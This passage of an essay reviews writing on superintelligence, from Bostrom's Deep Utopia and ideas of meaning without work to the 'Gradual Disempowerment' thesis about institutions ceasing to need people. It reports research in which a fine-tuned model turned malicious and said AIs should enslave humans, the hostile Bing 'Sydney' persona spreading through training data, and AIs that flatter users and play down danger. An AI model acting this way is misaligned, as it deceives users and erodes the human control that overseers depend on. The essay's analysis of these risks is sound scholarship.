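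Bostrom, her main source, dislikes this sort of writing. He told Fitch that he seldom says "exponential" because people now use it to mean "fast". He also complained that people treat big questions as a licence to cut the tether of a hot-air balloon and let it drift with the "symbolic winds", when they should think about them as carefully as they do about small ones. But Bostrom uses figurative language too, including in that complaint. He opened his book with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl before they have learned to tame one, and he admitted to Fitch that he makes "attempts at poetic wording" to get people to look up from the plot of soil in front of them.

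Khan says that comparing a superintelligence to a natural event should suggest "a mood, an atmosphere", so she could reply that she never claimed to explain how one works. Most people will never read a technical paper but will still picture superintelligence somehow, and it is better that they picture a hurricane than a nerd.

This is a fair reply, but it makes metaphor a supplement to plain description, and Khan claims more than that. She says that without symbolic language people can't form any intuitive sense of how fast a machine might think. But arithmetic conveys the speed fairly well. At ten million times human speed, a machine could do nearly four months of human thinking in one second. Bostrom also lists what a superintelligence could do in a plain table of tasks, including hacking, persuasion and long-range planning. The table is easier to check than the hurricane metaphor, though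 people may remember the metaphor longer.

### Who made the bomb

For Khan, the most chilling metaphor in Bostrom's book is that humanity is like a child in a room with no adults, cradling an undetonated bomb. Bostrom's own version has many children, each of whom can set it off. He says that one sensible child could put the bomb down, back out of the room and fetch a grown-up, but he thinks it almost hopeless to expect them all to do so. Having many children changes the image from one of innocence to one of a political problem, a race that nobody can leave safely.

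Khan's comparisons of superintelligence to hurricanes and stars leave out the people building it. Bostrom's image of children with a bomb has a similar problem, because the children seem merely to have found it. In reality, some people are paid well to build AI, and the rest are exposed to the danger whether they like it or not. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the eccentric way a "small group of companies" is pursuing AI and argues for intervention. Governments can regulate those companies, unlike the weather, whether or not superintelligence is a fairy tale.

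The choice of image may affect what people think they should do. In a 2011 study by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, people who read a short report describing crime in a city as a beast favoured policing more than those who read that it was a virus, though some later experiments found little or no such effect. Describing a superintelligence as a hurricane might similarly lead people to prepare for it without asking who is responsible for it.

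Khan came to accept much of this. In a note to the 2020 version of her essay, she says that she originally made no room for politics and now thinks that "Speculation is a political act". She also added a passage on how companies and states were already using AI, for example for facial recognition. But she kept the images of the hurricane and the sovereign whose choices have nothing to do with us. The note contains a better image than either, that most of us live outside "the war rooms" where people make the important design decisions. This resembles the locked kingdom in the 2015 version, but with humans inside.

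### Machines trained on human writing

Bostrom's warning against anthropomorphism fitted the machines he had in mind, whose programmers would specify their goals. A program written to count the digits of pi need not resemble a person. His main exception was a digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit the original's motives. Large language models fit neither description, because engineers first train them to predict enormous quantities of human writing. They might therefore inherit something from people without being copies of anyone's brain.

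Some recent experiments suggest that they do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects or declared that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The result is puzzling if we think of the model as a hurricane, but it makes more sense if the model had learned from human writing what sort of character secretly gives people faulty code, and had begun to act like that character in general.

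In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend this explanation to AI assistants in general. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. They therefore recommend reasoning about the assistant's psychology in partly human terms. They leave open whether something in the model besides the assistant might have aims of its own.

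Human terms do not accurately describe a model's internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how one of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as a schoolchild would. It had learned this human explanation separately from the method it actually used. Khan's warning therefore still applies to the computation, even if it is too strong for the model's character.

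A humanlike machine would not necessarily be safe, either. Bostrom notes that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, and that it is hard to predict how even a good person would act with superhuman intelligence and a chance to rule the world. It is also unclear how long models will resemble humans. The more companies train them by rewarding success instead of imitation, the less reason there is to expect them to keep human habits.

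Marks and his co-authors also recommend adding more examples of good AIs to the training data. Khan worried that people would learn what to expect of an AI from stories about murderous machines. If Marks and his co-authors are right, AIs may be learning the same thing from those stories, which is a harm Khan did not foresee.

### A flashlight in the dark

Khan admits that better poetic language probably won't save humanity from a superintelligence that crushes or sidelines it, but she also says it could reduce existential risk and bring "strategic advantages". Both can be true only if the advantages are small, and she gives no example of a decision that a better metaphor would improve. Her more modest comparison, to carrying a flashlight in the dark, seems about right, because better language may help people avoid some mistakes but won't stop whatever is coming.

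Khan makes another claim that does not depend on survival. She writes that as our metaphors become less human, we could end up "feeling more human, more rooted, more like ourselves". An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies recalls an older, opposite fear, that intelligent machines would dehumanise us. People worried less that the machines would dominate us than that we might become like them after investing our best qualities in them. The essay compares this with the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach's theory that believers had invested their best qualities in God.

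If that is the danger, Khan's remedy is sensible. People who call a machine wise and caring may come to think less of their own wisdom and care, and calling it a hurricane instead reserves those words for people. But Khan doesn't always follow her own advice. She wants to "capture and praise" a machine whose mind she compares to a clear and endless lake, in which people see themselves as tools and bundles of nerves. This is close to the worship Feuerbach described.

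Bostrom also ends by hoping that people will "hold on to our humanity", by which he means common sense and good-humoured decency. He wants these qualities partly because people will need them to solve the problem. Khan expects the qualities to grow stronger just from people imagining something that lacks them, whether or not anyone solves the problem. This could happen even if the superintelligence were unaware of people.

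## Nick Bostrom, 2024: a good life with nothing left to contribute

Unlike Khan's superintelligence, which takes no notice of people, the one Bostrom (2024) imagined in *Deep Utopia* does whatever they ask. His earlier book *Superintelligence* was mainly about AI going wrong. Here he supposes that people build AI safely, govern it well and share the wealth, and that human effort then has no practical use, which he calls a "post-instrumental" condition. He asks what people would live for if they could also reshape their own bodies and minds more or less at will. When Bostrom launched the book, he asked whether a greyhound had ever considered what it would do with the mechanical lure after catching it.

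Bostrom considers the complete loss of useful work and sets the other kinds of exclusion aside. He leaves open how people would keep their political leverage once nobody depended on them, a problem that other researchers took up in 2025. Calum Chace, who writes about AI, finds a solved world implausible because every problem people have solved so far has revealed several more. He may be right, but the question of how to live well with nothing left to contribute arises as soon as machines are better than people at dealing with problems, even if new ones keep appearing.

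### A week of lectures

The book is a kind of novel with little plot. An older Bostrom lectures at a university from Monday to Saturday. Students interrupt, the lights fail and a fire alarm goes off. Three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafax, slip in to listen and afterwards discuss the lectures at the public baths.

The lecturer also assigns two fables as reading. In one, a fox called Feodore writes letters to his uncle about trying, with little success, to make the forest a better place with a pig as his mentor. In the other, a very rich man leaves his fortune to his space heater because it did more for him than the people around him did. His trustees must work out how to benefit a thing that wants nothing. They give the heater an AI, it gradually becomes superintelligent, and a character finally asks whether they should have let it refuse.

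In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander could find only the vaguest connection between Feodore the fox and the lectures. One possible connection is the contrast between Feodore, who has hardly any means of meeting the many needs in his forest, and the trustees, who have almost unlimited means but a beneficiary who needs nothing. Anyone trying to do good in utopia would be in roughly the trustees' position.

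According to Kirkus Reviews, the invented lecturer let Bostrom keep some distance from his ideas and attack them from several sides. In an interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom said he designed the book as an experience, not as an argument for a thesis. If people in a laboratory or a government ever have to decide what sort of future to make, he wants them to have something to read first, because their answer may depend on the attitude they bring. He would like them to be generous and playful, and philosophical treatises seldom encourage playfulness.

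The book's form also lets Bostrom avoid some hard work. A dean stops the last lecture before the lecturer can reveal the meaning of life. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, regrets that the book has no ordinary conclusion to draw the argument together.

Alexander complains that none of Bostrom's stories takes place in utopia, and he doubts that he could write such a story himself. Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write about a superhuman hero. Alexander's problem is different, because his characters could be ordinary people but would have no troubles to build a plot around. A happy marriage also makes a poor novel and is still worth having, so the difficulty may come more from what stories need than from any fault in utopia.

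### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom uses "redundancy" to mean that human effort is no longer needed. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for pay, because machines do every job better and more cheaply. In deep redundancy, people have no practical need even to exercise, study, shop or bring up their own children.

In shallow redundancy, for example, robots take a gardener's job, but she has a share of the wealth and more time for the tomatoes she grows at home. She still has practical reasons to grow them. They taste better than shop tomatoes, the digging keeps her fit, she learns about soil, and gardening improves her mood.

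In deep redundancy, she loses these reasons too. A machine can grow tomatoes that she likes better than her own. Microscopic robots can condition her muscles while she sleeps, an AI can edit her brain to give her knowledge of soil, and a harmless drug can give her the same mood. Her only remaining reason to garden is that she likes it.

Many gardeners are partly in this position already. Their vegetables would be very expensive if they charged for their time, but they don't seem to mind. Losing one practical reason at a time may do little harm, but Bostrom asks what happens when people lose all of them. He compares the chores and bills that shape a life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Insects grow a new exoskeleton before they shed the old one, and people may likewise need something new to shape their lives before the chores and bills disappear.

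Shallow redundancy has a few possible exceptions. Chace mentions jobs in which customers insist on a conscious worker, though these too would disappear if machines became conscious. The end of paid work also would not mean that everybody had enough. Bostrom points out that no amount of economic growth can satisfy two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. In his utopia, the loser would still want a larger yacht but could not get one by working harder.

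Parenting is harder to give up than growing tomatoes. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* reports Bostrom's argument that if an AI nanny would raise a child better, "D.I.Y. parenting" always does some harm. The nanny would even have whatever flaws are good for a child. But this argument counts anything short of the best available care as harm. By that standard, a father harms his daughter by reading her a story if the actor next door would have read it better. The argument also treats parents as suppliers of a service, while most small children want their own mother and would be unhappy with a better replacement. Chace reports a simpler point, that raising children would occupy only a small part of a very long life.

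### Pleasure, tea and chair legs

Bostrom proposes five things that could still make life good: pleasure, rich experience, activity done for its own sake, purposes that people adopt, and ties to other people and to traditions. The Independent calls these his "five rings of defence" against futility. The obvious worry is that a purpose invented to fill the time is not a real purpose.

That worry doesn't apply to pleasure, because a hot bath doesn't need a purpose. Bostrom thinks that people who sneer at pleasure are imagining drug addicts on dirty mattresses, and that the pleasures of utopia might be its single most important benefit. Relying on pleasure alone is open to the same objection as Bernal's contented zoo, whose keepers could produce contentment at will.

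Rich experience adds something to be pleased about, such as beauty, a truth or another person's goodness. People might eventually run out of profound truths to admire, but Bostrom observes that they can always make more tea. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Bostrom suggests that the 162,330th cup, drunk on one's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as a cup drunk a century earlier.

Bostrom is less comfortable with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer has rewired his mind to exult in carving chair legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. Bostrom says that such a man no longer gets bored, but his life is still boring. The tea drinker's life is repetitive too, so repetition can't be the only problem with Peer's. The difference seems to be that she enjoys the tea because of what it is like, while Peer's enjoyment is arbitrary, since he would exult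 just as much over paper clips if he had set himself to do so.

Activities that people enjoy for their own sake avoid this trouble. Someone who sings in the kitchen for pleasure loses nothing if a machine could produce a better recording. Banks recalls in *What awaits us?* that in 2004 Bostrom feared competition would eliminate joking, poetry and hobbies, which do little for survival. In *Deep Utopia*, such activities make up much of what is left for people to do, and they are safe because Bostrom assumes that nobody needs to compete.

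### The Grasshopper's games

Many people want to achieve something as well as enjoy themselves. For them, Bostrom proposes artificial purposes, and his example is golf. Nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, but a player who adopts that goal, along with the rule that she may move the ball only with a club, has something to do that no machine can do for her.

The philosopher Bernard Suits had built a utopia from this idea in *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue that the University of Toronto Press published in 1978, according to Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*. Its hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in winter, but in Suits's version he dies on principle, defending play against work. The Marginalian (2026) quotes the objection of his disciple Skepticus that people are part grasshopper and part ant, and that labour "is valuable because it permits us to play".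 The Grasshopper can accept this, because it makes work worth doing for the sake of play, and in a world without winters people could play without having to work.

Suits defined playing a game by four conditions:

1. The player aims at something that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
2. She uses only the means that the rules permit.
3. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
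4. She accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

His shorter version is that playing a game is the "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". On either version, deep redundancy does not threaten games. Helicopters can already take people up mountains, but climbers do not feel redundant, because riding in a helicopter is not climbing. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that competitive video gaming is a fast-growing industry even though computers can comfortably beat the players.

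A golfer's purpose is therefore invented but still real, because it governs what she does, takes skill and can end in failure. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) uses the work of Suits and the philosopher Thomas Hurka to argue that a life of games would allow a distinct kind of flourishing. Hurka's idea is roughly that doing something difficult is worthwhile in itself, even if the result is useless. But the golfer's purpose still doesn't make her useful to other people, since nobody is worse off if she gives up at the ninth hole.

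The philosopher Christopher Yorke raises another objection, described in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). Suits urged people to start devising wonderful games for utopia but never described any, so Yorke concludes that Suits's utopia is unintelligible. That seems too strong, since someone in 1850 could have understood that there would be new games without being able to describe a video game. Suits also may not have been offering a plan. Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort, in *Utopia and the meaning of life*, read his utopia as a device for thinking about how to live.

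Alexander's doubts about sport are more specific. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could use a person's genes and training to predict exactly how much they would lift in two years, the result would be nearly settled before the contest began. If everyone had an artificial body, the richest competitor might buy the best one. These changes would certainly spoil betting, but they would do less harm to the people who run marathons now with no hope of winning. Athletes could also agree not to consult the computer, just as golfers agree not to carry the ball.

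Some people would also want real danger. Alexander likes Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse cannot call for rescue. But he asks what should happen if the dying climber changes her mind and shouts for help. It would be hard to call a society that ignored her a utopia, but rescuing her would remove the danger she came for.

Suits himself doubted whether people could bear such a life. Near the end of the dialogue, the Grasshopper imagines utopians who decide that life isn't worth living if it is only a game. They might persuade themselves that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by machines, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. They would want somebody to need the houses they built, and games cannot provide that need.

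### Giving a friend something to do

Bostrom thinks people could still give one another real purposes. Suppose Anna cares about what Ben wants, and Ben wants her to do something herself. Anna then has a goal that she did not invent and that no machine can achieve for her. Bostrom suggests that people might form such wishes deliberately, as gifts.

Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky". In his version, one person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, and the friend then prevents that misery by reaching the top. The friend's help is needed only because of the pledge.

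Not all such wishes are gimmicks. A boy who wants his father to come to the school play wants his father in particular, not the best available audience, and he isn't trying to give his father something to do. In Greenberg's example, a couple would be disappointed if their friend had an AI write the wedding speech, even if the speech was excellent. One way to distinguish these wishes from the Everest case is to ask whether the person would still have the wish if the other person already had plenty to do. The boy would still want his father there, but the friend who pledged to be sad would no longer have a reason to.

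Traditions work in a similar way. Alexander points out that people can't send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur, and that a database wouldn't fulfil a grandmother's hope that her descendants would remember her. But he wonders how people could pray with no unmet needs, or atone if they could edit out the tendency to sin. Giving thanks and mourning would survive better than asking for things, because they don't depend on wanting anything a machine could supply.

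Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) also treats social ties as the main source of purpose, and says that Bostrom underplays traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. Someone who had absorbed such a tradition might have no difficulty with the greyhound's question.

Bostrom suspects that there are many more gentle reasons like these, which urgent needs hide as sunlight hides the stars. Without poverty or disease to fight, people might notice how much it matters to honour their ancestors or to arrange a day in a pleasing way. The comparison assumes that these reasons exist, but people with nothing urgent to do might instead exaggerate the importance of small things, as they sometimes do in retirement homes and at royal courts.

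### Whether being needed can be replaced

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz praised *Deep Utopia* as brilliant, but his theory of meaning implies that the lives it describes would not be meaningful. Hammerton explains that, for Metz, people live meaningfully only if they aim at what is good and succeed in bringing some of it about. Nobody could do that once machines made all human effort redundant, and pleasure or pastimes such as golf would not make up for it. Bostrom agrees that this follows from Metz's theory. He replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, with more opportunity than they have now, and asks why that would not be enough.

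However, a person can produce value without being needed. If a woman cooks dinner for a friend while a robot stands by to cook a better one, she has still produced something good, because the dinner feeds him. But she can no longer think that he would have gone hungry without her. Metz's condition, as Hammerton states it, might therefore be easier to meet in utopia than either Hammerton or Bostrom allows, though the complaint about not being needed would remain.

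Agatonović (2025), replying to Bostrom, points out that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. But people can develop their abilities without being needed, as amateur violinists do. They need others to depend on them only if they want to make a difference to somebody who would otherwise go without. Many people are proudest of making that difference, whether by nursing patients, supporting a family or fixing office equipment that none of their colleagues can fix.

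Still, it would be strange to want other people to go on needing things. A doctor who regretted a cure because it would leave her without patients would have forgotten what medicine is for. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made the general point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He wrote that a world as bad as this one offers many activities whose importance nobody can question, but that life really would be absurd if getting rid of misery were the only thing that mattered. There would be no point in curing people who had nothing worth doing once they were well.

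Being needed does not guarantee a meaningful life, either. In an earlier essay, "The Absurd" (1971), Nagel imagined people learning that other creatures were raising them for food. The creatures would need them, just as people needed Butler's sheep, but that would not give their lives meaning.

Bostrom therefore has a good reply to anyone who says that life is worthless unless somebody needs it, but a weaker one to the nurse who says she will miss being needed. Hammerton observes that there is a difference between suggesting that beauty and pleasure might make up for a loss of meaning and defending a way to weigh them against each other. Bostrom doesn't try to defend one, so his optimism depends on a comparison he never makes.

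### Nagel on being small

Another question, besides what people would do all day, is whether their lives would matter less because greater minds existed. Bi (2025) writes in the introduction to an interview with Bostrom that Copernicus took away humanity's special place in the universe, Darwin took away its special place in nature, and AI now threatens its last source of pride, its intelligence.

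In "The Absurd", Nagel examined the usual reasons for feeling that life is pointless and found most of them confused. People say that nothing they do now will matter in a million years. He answered that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do today will not matter then. People also say that they are tiny and live only briefly, but he argued that a life that is absurd at seventy years would be no less absurd if it lasted forever or if the person filled the universe.

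Nagel thought that life is absurd for a different reason. People cannot help taking their lives seriously, yet they can always step back and see that they could not defend the basis of their deepest concerns to a determined doubter. A mouse's life is not absurd, because a mouse cannot step back. Nagel recommended responding to absurdity with irony rather than despair.

If he is right, superintelligence changes very little. People could step back and look at their lives long before computers existed, and being slower than a machine no more counts against a life than being smaller than a star does. A superintelligence that could reflect on its own aims would presumably find them absurd too.

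### Kahane on what else there is

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, agrees with Nagel that size is irrelevant, since a pain is just as bad in a large universe as in a small one. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, notes that Kahane adds an account of significance to Nagel's point about scale.

Kahane distinguishes significance from value. A thing is significant if it has, or brings about, enough value to deserve attention, and how much attention it deserves depends on what else is being considered. A stain on a suit is a small misfortune at a wedding, but the same stain deserves no thought at the scene of a terrible accident. Similarly, an event that fills pages of the *Didcot Gazette* may get no mention in a history of England.

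Cosmic significance is how much attention something deserves when everything that exists is considered. Kahane rejects the common assumption that the universe's size makes humans almost insignificant, arguing that nearly all of it is empty. If there is no life elsewhere, life on Earth may be the only thing of value, and humans are immensely significant if their intelligence gives them special value. If the universe is full of other civilisations, humans are much less significant, and less still if those civilisations have achieved far more.

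He also denies that significance requires a large effect on the universe. A supernova has an enormous effect, but if it makes no difference to anything of value, it has no significance.

Kahane wrote about stars, God and aliens rather than machines, but his account has fairly clear consequences for them. Suppose first that the new minds are conscious and that their lives are worth far more than human ones. Humans would then matter less in the universe, but they would be worth as much as before. To put it crudely, suppose existing life on Earth has one unit of value and there is none elsewhere. If the new minds add 999 units, the share held by existing life falls from all the value there is to a thousandth, but it still has one unit.

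Unaltered humans might gain a little value if they became rare among trillions of artificial minds. Kahane says that a broken antique statue is more valuable if few others like it exist. Rarity would be a reason to preserve humans as unusual objects, though not out of friendship.

If machines ran the whole galaxy but felt nothing and had no value in themselves, humans and animals would still be the only things in it worth caring about for their own sake. Like an approaching asteroid, the machines would be important only because of what they could do to beings that matter. On Kahane's account, then, a machine cleverer than people would make them less significant only if its life had great value, and nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine has such a life.

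Having a smaller share of significance would not justify neglecting people or pushing them aside. Kahane allows that part of the gap between what has value and what we ought to care about comes from human limits, since nobody can attend to every pain on the planet. A superintelligence could attend to far more. Kahane also thinks that each person, as one among more than eight billion, is already insignificant even if humanity is not, yet nobody concludes that it is all right to rob individuals.

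Religious people have lived with a more extreme case for centuries. Kahane points out that humans would be negligible beside a God of infinite value, even if they were at the centre of the universe. Believers have not generally concluded that their lives are worthless, probably in part because most of them think God cares about them.

### Mattering, influencing and being needed

Humanity's importance to the universe can change without anyone noticing. If vastly superior beings exist in another galaxy, humans lost most of their cosmic significance long ago. A man visiting his sister in hospital still has just as much reason to go, because the visit matters for what it is worth to the two of them.

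Influence is different again. It is how much events depend on what a person does. A newborn baby decides nothing and nobody needs it to do anything, yet its death would be a catastrophe for its parents. A tyrant has great influence, but his country might be much better off without him. The engineer who keeps a town's water clean is badly needed, although she has little say in how the town is run and most people who drink the water have never heard of her.

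In every bystander story, people lose influence over what matters most. They lose importance to the universe only if the successors' lives have great value of their own. Whether people are still needed depends on how kind the successor is. Lem's Golem cures nobody, so the people around it still need doctors, teachers and plumbers. Bostrom's helpful machines would put all of them out of work. In this one respect, people are better off under a superintelligence that ignores them, even though it leaves their diseases uncured.

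The value people have to themselves and one another is the hardest for a superintelligence to take away by outperforming them. Most love is for a particular person, whom someone with better qualities usually can't replace. But Bostrom expects AI companions to become very good company, and he wonders whether the preference for real people is only a habit of his generation. Greenberg told him about a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with Greenberg than with an AI, but could no longer say this about all her friends. Existing attachments may be fairly safe, but children who grow up with machines that are more patient and amusing than other children may form fewer attachments to people.

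## "Gradual Disempowerment", 2025: institutions that stop needing people

Bostrom set aside the question of how people in his utopia would keep any political leverage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people might lose nearly all of it without anyone trying to take it. Although it is an academic paper with no characters, it is still a bystander story, in which the economy, the state and the culture slip out of people's control.

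"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a future in which humans lose influence by small steps, as institutions come to rely on AI instead of people. AI does more or less what companies and governments ask of it, and no machine has to rebel or scheme for people to lose influence.

### Why institutions have served people

A woman in a rich country can buy coffee on almost any street, although hardly any of the farmers, sailors and lorry drivers who supply it have heard of her. They work for money, and she has money mainly because somebody pays her to work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. An economy in which people mostly work for other people tends to give people what they want, though nobody designed it to.

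People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also steer them without trying, because institutions need their work. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers and a willing army has a reason to build schools and widen the vote. Even a dictator needs policemen, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

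Ideas, too, have depended on people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its believers usually declined along with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful an ideology could be. That limit would disappear if AIs could write, spread and select ideas among themselves. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its remarks, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models talk like Sydney.

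AI could end the need for people in all these places. Firms can copy it, run it all night and use it without paying a minimum wage. People who expect a machine to take over a job stop training for it, and employers stop teaching the skills, so the machine becomes even more attractive.

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes how this might look from inside a company. A financial firm adopts AI traders and makes more money than its rivals, who then copy it. Later, a board tries to overrule its AI and the share price plunges, because the AI had the better strategy. Each decision is sensible for whoever makes it, but together they cause harm. Butler's Erewhonian made much the same point about manufacturers who advanced the machines by pursuing their own interests.

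Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and their arts may flourish, but they have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to buy food in a country that looks wealthy. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares people at this stage to cattle on an industrial farm, whose food and shelter come from systems they can't understand or influence. The comparison is odd, since farmers feed cattle only because they need them. Working horses, which farmers stopped breeding once they had tractors, would fit the argument better.

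### A treasury that stops needing taxpayers

The argument is easier to judge for a single institution. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wage earners' income and purchases, and 20% from companies.

1. Firms replace staff with AI because their rivals are doing so. Wages shrink and the AI companies' profits grow, until those companies supply 80% of the revenue.
2. The finance minister can afford either better schools or more power stations. Schools used to pay for themselves through the taxes their pupils later paid. Now power stations do, because the AI companies need electricity. She builds the power stations and uses some of the revenue to give everyone a basic income.
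3. Citizens used to support the government, and now the government supports them.
4. The AI companies ask for lower taxes and mention that they could move abroad. They also own most of the media, where their request gets a sympathetic hearing.
5. The basic income falls behind rents. People go on strike, but nothing stops, and the police drones have no cousins in the crowd.

The minister may be very fond of children throughout. The money for the clinics comes from the power stations, so a minister who refused to build power stations would soon have less to spend on children too.

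The chain also shows how trouble spreads from one system to another. Lost wages change what the government depends on, and the companies' money changes what voters read. "Gradual Disempowerment" adds that a remedy in one system can shift the burden to another. The basic income, for example, repairs the economy by making people rely on the state, just when the state has less reason to listen to them.

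The best evidence for the chain comes from rentier states, which get more of their income from oil or similar sources than from taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, draws the same parallel but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which give their citizens free health care and many other benefits. But Saudis can't vote out their government. Their position looks like relative disempowerment, and it suggests that a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still look after them while giving them little say.

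Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because it was already one when it found the oil. If so, countries should settle how to tax and share AI's profits while governments still need their citizens. *Position* reaches the same conclusion.

The third step of the chain is the least certain. In most rich countries, pensioners receive more from the state than they pay in, and few employers need them, yet politicians are anxious to please them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers, who expect to be pensioners one day and who keep the country running in the meantime, and there has not yet been an election in which none of the voters were needed for anything besides voting.

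### Owners, advisers and abolitionists

People might keep control by owning the machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the humans who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, he argues, governments can tax away more than half and give it to people.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) supports the claim that there would be enough money to compensate workers who lose out to AI. In its model, AI lowers the wages of workers it can replace and raises the wages of workers it helps. Total output grows, so a tax on the winners can leave every worker better off. The model does not show that a government would keep collecting and sharing this money once it no longer depended on the workers who lost out.

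The value of ownership also depends on the law that protects it and the owner's ability to use it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Defenders of the paper often mention the British king, who has no say in how officials spend the taxes they collect in his name. This example is less helpful because English kings lost their power through conflict rather than gradual administrative change, with Parliament's supporters beheading one king and driving out another.

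Davidson concludes that power would concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials, and he sees no good reason why they would then lose it to the machines. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, though everyone else would be bystanders in either case.

He also thinks that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its users want, would prevent the worst outcomes. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, could ask a truthful AI where their policies were leading, and it could help them negotiate an agreement to stop. Because the danger would grow slowly, people could also study it as it appeared.

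A warning is enough if the person who hears it can act alone. Suppose two rival companies each have an excellent AI. One tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and the other adds that its human managers must stay in charge. If this condition slows decisions from seconds to days, the second company may lose, even though both had perfect advice. If it causes almost no disadvantage, the second company can keep its managers. The objection and the reply therefore both depend on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep people in charge, which nobody has measured.

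An AI must also be aligned with somebody in particular. A tax office's AI might serve the office faithfully without serving taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. That would help if the delegates were as capable as the AIs they argued against, but poor people might not be able to afford delegates that capable.

Davidson tries to build the best case for the view he doubts. In his version, people come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger. Some still buy honest AIs, but the rest take the resulting warnings as an attack on their status. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

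Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects as a sociologist to the scenario in "Gradual Disempowerment", where every change strengthens the next and society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

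Institutions sometimes act on values against their own interests. In 1833 the British parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and spent about 40% of the government's yearly budget on compensating the slave owners. The enslaved people had no votes to offer, but they had some leverage, since a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831–32 had shown the danger of keeping slavery. The example supports Jedlička, and also the idea that conscience is more effective when combined with fear.

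"Gradual Disempowerment" allows for resistance, but predicts that people, companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't. Duvenaud also expects plenty of political activity. If a basic income is people's only income, he says, the way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay them more, so many citizens may feel forced to become full-time activists. Their activism would be a kind of opposition, but much of it would consist of citizens competing with one another for the same money.

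"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring human influence, taxing AI's revenues, requiring human oversight and making democratic processes faster and more representative. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. A country that adopted such rules alone might fall behind those that did not, the same problem as with the two companies.

### Unemployment at 4%

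US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but factories and construction firms were hiring, partly because of the AI investment boom. For now, AI is creating some work for people who build things, as steam engines did for Butler's stokers.

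People count as unemployed only if they are looking for work and available for it. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month, which helps explain why unemployment fell while employers were cutting jobs. Economists point to retirement and tighter immigration as possible causes. The number of people who want work but aren't counted in the labour force also fell, by 547,000, which weighs against the idea that AI discouraged people from looking.

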